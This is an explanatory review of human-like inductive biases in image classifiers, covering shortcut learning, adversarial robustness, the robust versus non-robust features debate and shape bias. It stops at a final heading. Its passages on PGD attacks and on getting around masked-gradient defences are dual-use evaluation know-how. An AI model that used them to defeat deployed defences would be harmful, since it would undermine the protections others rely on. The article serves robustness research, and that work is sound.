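# Human-like inductive biases in AI models: effects on robustness, accuracy and interpretability

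## What a human-like bias is, and how robustness and interpretability are measured

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system favor one pattern over another when both fit its training data. Every system that learns from examples needs one, because a finite set of examples never rules out all the wrong answers. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture, the training data and the training algorithm.

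A human-like inductive bias, or human-like prior, is one that researchers add deliberately so that a model uses the features people use, makes the errors people make, or treats things as similar when people do. Most of this work concerns image recognition, where standard networks have two well-known faults. They can misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to see, and they often rely on patterns that people cannot understand. If both faults arise because networks learn different patterns from the ones people use, biasing them towards the human patterns might fix both. Testing this idea takes care, because robustness in particular is easy to overestimate.

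### One set of pictures, three rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort the pictures correctly by at least three rules: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing it on new pictures from the same source cannot show which rule it learned, because all three work on those pictures too.

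The network had three fully connected layers, so each unit in the first layer had its own weight for every pixel. It learned to identify objects by their location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between the two. According to the researchers, a convolutional network could not have relied on location in this way. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths explain why in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*: convolution slides the same small filter across the whole picture and detects the same pattern everywhere. With the same pictures and labels, the architecture determines which rule the network can easily learn.

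Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes the ordinary test but fails on systematically different data. When location and shape both predict the labels in the training pictures, nothing in those pictures shows that location is the wrong rule. People object to it because they intended the model to use shape.

Much smaller design choices can also affect which features a network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment with collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. The usual activation function, the formula each unit applies to its summed input, left the network prone to a shortcut. Other activation functions steered learning towards one half or the other but did not eliminate shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature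 predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and reports that networks can over-rely on an available feature even when another is more predictive.

### Where a human-like bias can go in

Researchers who want a more human-like model have four main places to intervene.

- **Architecture.** Convolution is the oldest example. A more literal one is a first stage that simulates the eye or the visual cortex.
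- **Training images.** Altered pictures can make a shortcut useless. If texture no longer predicts the object, the network has to find something else, and its shape bias (how often it goes by shape when shape and texture disagree) may rise.
- **Training targets.** Instead of a bare label such as "cat", the network can learn to reproduce human similarity judgments or recorded brain activity.
- **Loss function.** This is the formula that scores the network's errors during training. An extra term can penalise the network for relying on regions of a picture that people ignore.

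The last two overlap in practice, since a new target usually needs a new term in the loss. Geirhos and colleagues also count the optimisation procedure as a source of bias, because large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones help a network learn complex patterns and memorise.

The argument for giving models human-like biases starts from how well people cope with change. *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* contrasts brains, which generalise across drastic changes in sensory input, with artificial networks, whose rather nonspecific biases often lead them to rely on patterns that hold only in the training data. But a more human-like model is not necessarily a better one, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine one may want a system that improves on human performance.

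### Adversarial examples and what epsilon allows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original class. The threat model defines "slightly" by specifying the set of changes an attacker may make. In image work, this set usually contains every change whose size, in a stated norm, is at most a number called epsilon (ε).

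The most common norm, ℓ∞, measures only the largest change to any single value. Digital pictures normally store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ε of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 4, about 1.6% of the range. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets an attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

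These limits only crudely approximate human perception, and a large enough ε makes the test meaningless because neither a classifier nor a person could recognise the altered image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

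Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy at an ε of 4/255 for one defended network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A robust accuracy means little without its ε. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models at ε values no higher than 1/255, so that the scores would spread widely enough to tell the models apart.

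### Corruption robustness is something else

Corruption robustness is accuracy under untargeted damage such as blur, noise or fog. The usual test is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It covers common corruptions rather than worst-case attacks and contains 75 algorithmically generated corruptions, according to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate varies a lot with the set of corruptions used, because a network's results on some corruptions largely predict its results on others.

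People often confuse corruption robustness with robust accuracy, partly because papers call both "robustness". Corruption robustness is measured with damage such as fog, which is the same whichever network is being tested. Robust accuracy is measured against an attacker, who searches all permitted changes for the one that does most harm to that particular network. Random damage will almost never match that change. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that a network can resist random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence which attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. Better performance on blurred or noisy pictures is therefore a real gain for a human-like model, but it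 isn't evidence that the model can resist an attacker.

### Adversarial training, one step at a time

The standard technical defence copies nothing from people. Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at each step and trains the network on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

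Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the image from the permitted set S, and L for the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted change that increases the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimization chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the data.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of it is:

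$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each colour value in the picture. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so each value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step α. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8, a step of 2 and seven steps, on the 0 to 255 scale. A colour value of 120 can therefore move between 112 and 128. The attack starts from a random permitted point, say 127. If raising the value raises the loss, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. If lowering it raises the loss, the step takes it to 125. After seven steps on all values together, the network trains on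 the attacked picture under its original label.

The network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training but only 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also needs a large network, because small ones trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every picture.

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack used. It was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Only the lowest figure can be called robust accuracy, and even that is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack may be found.

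### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. With gradient masking, it doesn't, so the attack fails and the model looks robust when it isn't. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that defences that mask gradients target weaknesses in some attacks and leave the adversarial examples in place.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced masked gradients to three causes and found a way around each. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative. The attacker keeps that operation on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences add randomness, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group chains together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, which the attacker can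 address with a change of variables. The paper examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

Masking can also come from rounding. Croce and Hein note that when a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer stores it as zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant makes it more certain without changing its decisions. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues, dividing the scores by a constant alone gave a much more accurate assessment of its robustness.

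They assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to catch such cases. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, in percent, at an ε of about 8/255.

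| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD variant with cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Robust accuracy first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all, Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

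The attacks give similar results in the first row. In the other three, Square Attack does more damage than the gradient-based attack, which should not happen because the gradient-based attack has strictly more information. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of masking. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails even when the size of the change is unlimited. Across 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

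Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, so passing it does not by itself show that a defence is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they tested, although nearly all had already faced adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A credible claim of robustness therefore needs both AutoAttack and an attack built for that defence. The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for both by listing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, the result of the strongest evaluation so far, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically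 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

This also applies to human-like models. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks with a simulated visual cortex from their study because they could not run AutoAttack on them, a failure they attributed to altered or masked gradients. This puts earlier claims of the networks' robustness in doubt, though it does not show that the networks are weak.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

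Interpretability is also easy to misjudge, because an explanation can be good in two different ways. An explanation of a classifier's decision, often a heat map over the picture, is faithful if it shows what the model used and plausible if it looks sensible to people, whether or not the model used what it shows.

An explanation can look plausible to a person without being faithful to the model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. A heat map that highlighted the lungs would look right to a doctor but misrepresent how the network made its predictions. A faithful one would highlight the token, which would look absurd to the doctor.

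Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. To test plausibility, researchers can ask people to rate the explanation or compare it with regions that people have marked. To test faithfulness, they have to change the input, by covering a token the explanation highlights, and see whether the prediction changes. Human approval cannot replace the second test, because people readily assume that a system that gives human-like answers reaches them the way a human would. To guard against this assumption, Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology. Their version says that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result.

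The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters for human-like priors. Training a network so that its heat maps match human ones might change only the heat maps, or it might also change which features the network uses. In the second case, its explanations could become more plausible and stay faithful.

### Copying people or only defending the model

Adversarial training requires a specified set of changes that an attacker may make to an input, but no theory of human vision. It protects mainly against changes in that set. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness when the attacker's changes are bounded by a different measure. A model that used the same features as people should be unaffected by any change people ignore, whether or not it was in the set, and people might also be able to follow the model's reasons. However, human-like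 features could reduce accuracy, or a determined attacker could still fool the model.

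## The experiment that separated robust from non-robust features

The case for human-like biases depends on the idea that small changes fool a network because it has learned patterns that people do not use. But adversarial examples could also be errors caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Better training would then remove them without any reference to human vision. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether such errors were enough to explain adversarial examples. They rebuilt the training pictures so that only certain patterns could help a network predict the labels, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on ordinary pictures.

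### Useful and robustly useful features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and they consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful if its average agreement with the label is at least ρ, a number above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

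It is γ-robustly useful if the agreement is still at least γ after an attacker has picked, for each picture, the most harmful change δ from the permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ is zero. It correlates with the correct class on unmodified images, but an attack makes that correlation negative.

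Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict the label, so a network uses both a dog's ears and a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, where relying on non-robust features such as the texture leads to mistakes.

### Filtering the pictures through a robust network

Because nobody can list the features in a set of photographs and delete the brittle ones, Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. They ran each training picture through an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer, from which the network computes its decision. They then used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to alter another, randomly chosen training picture so that it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first picture's label.

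The new picture therefore contains whatever the robust network relies on. Everything else comes from the random starting picture and is unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built another set in the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. They then trained new networks on each set without any attacks. The table gives percent accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, with the attacker's changes limited in the ℓ2 norm.

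| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered through a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

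Changing only the pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller ε from about 4% to 48%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to filter the pictures, so the pictures did not simply encode the filtering network's weights. However, the filtered pictures gave much less protection than adversarial training did, and critics later raised that gap.

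### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and used projected gradient descent to alter the picture, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the altered picture as the target class. To a person, the altered pictures look like normal photographs with wrong labels.

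The researchers made two versions of the dataset. In the random-target set, they chose each picture's target class at random. In the fixed-target set, they gave each picture the label of the next class on the list, so for example all the dogs were labeled "frog". They trained networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

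| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random-target set | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned to recognise real dogs from pictures whose only link to the label "dog" was a perturbation too small for people to notice. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the attacked network, a new network could not have learned anything from them that worked on ordinary photographs.

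The fixed-target result is lower, but it is stronger evidence that the network learned from the perturbations. In that set, the visible content also predicts the assigned label, which is wrong, so a network that learned from the shapes would call every test dog a frog and score close to zero on the true labels. The CIFAR-10 network scored only 16.2% against the shifted labels, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the shapes. The pattern reversed when the researchers built the set by attacking an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on it scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because the attack had put few predictive non-robust features into the pictures.

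Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately. If both networks learned the same brittle patterns from similar data, changing those patterns would affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with one network. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

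### A worked example with two features

An invented example with two features shows why ordinary training picks up a brittle pattern and what a model loses by giving it up. Feature 1 has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 2 has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both are normally distributed and independent within each class. Feature 2 is a much smaller signal, but it separates the classes more cleanly because its means lie two standard deviations from zero, while feature 1's lie only one.

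The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for feature 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for feature 2. It adds the weighted features and goes by the sign of the total. For the positive class, the total has a mean of 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 and a variance of 1² × 1 + 40² × 0.0025 = 5. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 98.7\%$$

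Now let an attacker shift each feature by up to 0.2. The total falls by 0.2 × (1 + 40) = 8.2, so its mean drops from 5 to −3.2:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{5-8.2}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 7.6\%$$

Almost all the damage comes through feature 2, whose mean the attacker moves from 0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that uses only feature 1 has a clean accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. The same attack lowers it only to Φ(0.8), or 78.8%, which is the highest accuracy any linear classifier can reach against this attacker.

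The formal definitions support the same conclusion. After scaling, feature 2 has a usefulness of 0.89 and feature 1 has 0.71, so ordinary training leads a model to rely more on feature 2. Under attack, feature 2's usefulness falls to −0.89 and feature 1's to 0.57.

Dropping feature 2 lowers clean accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 71.2 points, which is the basic trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues found that robustness can conflict with accuracy in their Gaussian model, as earlier work led by one of them had also concluded. But the conflict depends on the data. They also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces an accurate but fragile one. Robust training finds the robust one without losing accuracy.

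Their Gaussian analysis also explains what robust training does to the classifier. Against an attacker with a small ℓ2 budget, it learns the same class means as ordinary training but overstates the variances. A feature with true variance σ² gets the learned variance

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose 1/λ is 0.04 in the two-feature example. Feature 1's variance barely moves, from 1 to 1.08, while feature 2's rises from 0.0025 to about 0.051. Feature 2's weight, relative to feature 1's, falls from 40 to about 2. The resulting classifier has 88.6% clean accuracy and keeps 72.1% when the attacker shifts each feature by 0.2.

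Only the classifier's reliance on feature 2 has changed, while the data have stayed the same. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as enforcing a prior over features. It biases the classifier against features that a small permitted change to the input can greatly alter, however well they predict the label. The attacker's strength determines the balance between this prior and the data.

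### Two conclusions about people

Ilyas and colleagues first conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". For a classifier trained only for accuracy, a faint texture that predicts the label is as good a feature as an ear. The texture counts as brittle because people decided which pictures should be treated as the same.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also concludes that developers will need to build human priors into training to get models that are both robust and interpretable. If a model relies on patterns that people cannot see, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful and plausible. Some methods make explanations easier to read by imposing a prior on the explanation alone. On this argument, those methods hide features that the model uses, so developers would have to change the model itself.

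The experiments support the conclusion about adversarial examples more directly than the one about priors. They measured accuracy, not whether people could follow a model's explanations. The only prior they tested was adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit, and people contributed only the choice of limit. A "human prior" in this sense need not copy anything about how people see, which leaves open how models should be built.

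### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, together with the researchers' answers. One comment showed that the random-target result is weaker than it looks, because an attack towards a random class can slightly strengthen an ordinary, robust cue for that class. The labels are otherwise random, so even this faint cue predicts them, and a network could learn from it.

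Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which Goh treats as a weak lower bound. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. With the fixed-target set, the same features gave only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Robust cues may therefore account for a good part of the random-target result, but they do not explain the 43.7% from the fixed-target set.

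Goh also found a flaw in the definition of a non-robust feature. For a linear feature with weights a, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is the most usefulness an attacker with budget ε can remove, which depends on the size of the weights and how much the feature varies across the data. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part is predictive. The researchers accepted this criticism of their definition but pointed out that such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-target result. The attack would flip only the useless part, so the robust part would become tied to the wrong label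 and the new network would fail on ordinary test pictures.

In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether adversarial perturbations were special. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the same process explained this result too. Suppose a moderately accurate network associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on its labels will learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. On this reading, a network's mistakes can pass on useful features even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace's result makes the original mislabelled-picture experiment less strange, but it does not show that the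 transmitted features are useless.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, challenged the original paper's title by constructing adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. New networks trained on these examples did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit defects of a particular network and contain no useful features from the data.

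Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because a network without bugs could still rely on brittle features. They also denied that the data were the sole cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn certain features. This position is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It allows for other causes, such as superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, and it leaves open how many adversarial examples are bugs.

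### Features that depend on how a network learns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that predicting labels is too weak a test of a feature's usefulness. A meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of a dog would pass that test. They proposed that a truly useful feature should help across several learning methods, including self-supervised ones, which train on pictures without labels.

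Li and colleagues tried three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give altered copies of the same picture similar representations. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to restore pictures from noise. They applied each method to pictures filtered through a robust network and to pictures filtered through an ordinary one. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved on natural pictures.

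On CIFAR-10, images filtered through a robust network gave at least 79% of the natural accuracy under every training method. Images filtered through an ordinary network worked well under ordinary supervised training but gave as little as 31% under other methods. Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

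The way the pictures were made may explain part of this difference. A picture filtered through an ordinary network still looks mostly like its random starting picture, and self-supervised training doesn't use the label that would direct the network to the faint pattern underneath. The network therefore tends to represent the visible object, which doesn't match the label. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that non-robust features help supervised classifiers, and the 2023 results agree with that. But the results are evidence against the stronger claim that any learner can find these patterns in the data. The brittle features a network learns depend partly on its training task.

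Li and colleagues found stronger evidence against the claim about robustness. The original paper had tested its networks with strong versions of projected gradient descent because AutoAttack did not yet exist. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a network trained with labels on the filtered "robust" pictures had 14.35% robust accuracy against projected gradient descent and 12.37% against AutoAttack. With contrastive learning, robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 0.23%. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features alone do not make a robust model, and that defences must also deal with weaknesses in the model.

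### Telling bugs from features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with mislabelled pictures and got 62.0% accuracy from random targets and 33.4% from fixed ones. When they used Nakkiran's kind of adversarial example instead, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. The results therefore support both the original finding and Nakkiran's objection.

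They then estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting points. Such copies usually learn similar features, so a change that manipulates a real feature should affect them too, while a change that exploits a bug should affect only the attacked network. The researchers scored each adversarial example by how far it shifted the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the shift was as large as the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes involved, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

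The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. It includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the network's weights rather than the pictures during training.

| ℓ∞ limit on the attack | Ordinary network: robust accuracy (%) | Ordinary network: attacks scoring below 0.10 (%) | SAM network: robust accuracy (%) | SAM network: attacks scoring below 0.10 (%) |
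|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 27.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

For the ordinary network, most of the smallest successful attacks were bugs, but at 8/255 nearly all successful attacks manipulated features that the copies shared. The score assumes that separately trained copies learn similar features, and the researchers expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum. But a different check gave consistent results. When they applied the random flips, crops and colour changes used in training, about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class, while about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer returned to their true class.

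Networks trained on the filtered "robust" pictures are less robust than adversarially trained ones. In the replication, such a network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, against 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training. Bugs don't appear to be the main reason, since fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored as bugs. The network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though the filter was supposed to have removed them.

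*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) helps to explain how non-robust features survived. It reports that these features typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can interpret. A picture with a recognisable ear also contains the small patterns that make up the ear, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on those. Crawford and colleagues therefore reject the 2023 paper's reading of the gap. They think the weak results show that filtering a network's pictures cannot reliably force it to use robust features, not that robust features fail to protect it.

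The original experiment still shows that altering the data improves robustness, at least against small attacks, but it did not cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones. The brittle patterns may also be less foreign to people than the mislabelled pictures suggest, if many of them are fragments of things people recognise. And a bug is a defect of one particular network, which an identical network trained from another starting point may not have, so it is not a human phenomenon in the sense Ilyas and colleagues meant.

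The results with SAM bear on whether robustness needs a human prior. SAM assumes nothing about people, and it made bugs much rarer but did not make the features more robust. On average, a change of about 3/255 was enough to manipulate the features of both the ordinary network and the SAM network, while the adversarially trained network required about 13/255. That improvement required someone to specify in advance which changes to a picture should not matter.

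## Training networks to rely on shape rather than texture

People recognise a cat in a line drawing, so a human-like model should still recognise an object when its surface changes but its shape does not. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape, as people do, and then trained a network to do so. They claimed that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Later researchers have challenged both this claim and the paper's method of measuring shape bias.

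### A cat with an elephant's skin

In an ordinary photograph, an object's shape and texture both indicate the same category. To separate the two cues, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture and applies the surface patterns of another. For an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, rated "Indian elephant" most likely, at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

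The test covers 16 categories, such as cat, clock and bottle. It has 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape with a texture. Shape and texture come from the same category in 80 images and conflict in the other 1,200. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 category icons, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

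Shape bias is the number of shape decisions divided by the combined number of shape and texture decisions. Suppose a network names the shape category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 450, and some other category for 600. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25%. The 600 other answers are excluded from the calculation, although they are half the total.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

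### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the texture bias, because local patterns are enough to classify most ImageNet pictures. They built Stylized-ImageNet, which redraws every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the outlines, but the texture no longer predicts the label. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one used for the test images, so that a network could not do well just by adapting to one algorithm's output.

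A test with networks that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels showed that local patterns are much less useful for classifying images in Stylized-ImageNet than in ordinary ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among such a network's five best guesses 70.0% of the time. On Stylized-ImageNet, this fell to 10.0%, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so its architecture does not prevent it from learning shapes. The table shows the effect on accuracy and on the average error for ImageNet-C's corrupted images.

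| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72 | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias lost 16 percentage points of clean accuracy and did slightly worse than the ordinary network on ImageNet-C. It was more accurate on noisy images but much less accurate on two of the four kinds of blur, defocus and zoom. It beat the ordinary network on almost all of a separate set of distortions, including noise and low contrast. The improvements on ImageNet-C came from training on both kinds of picture, and the small gain in clean accuracy also required a final round of training on ImageNet. The network given that final round was also a better starting point for an object detector, raising its score on a standard benchmark from 70.7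 to 75.1.

The "robustness" in Geirhos and colleagues' title means resistance to image corruptions; they did not test adversarial attacks. They attributed this robustness to the network's shape-based representation, but stylized pictures also make the training data much more varied, which could improve robustness whether or not the network uses shape.

### Shape bias without robustness

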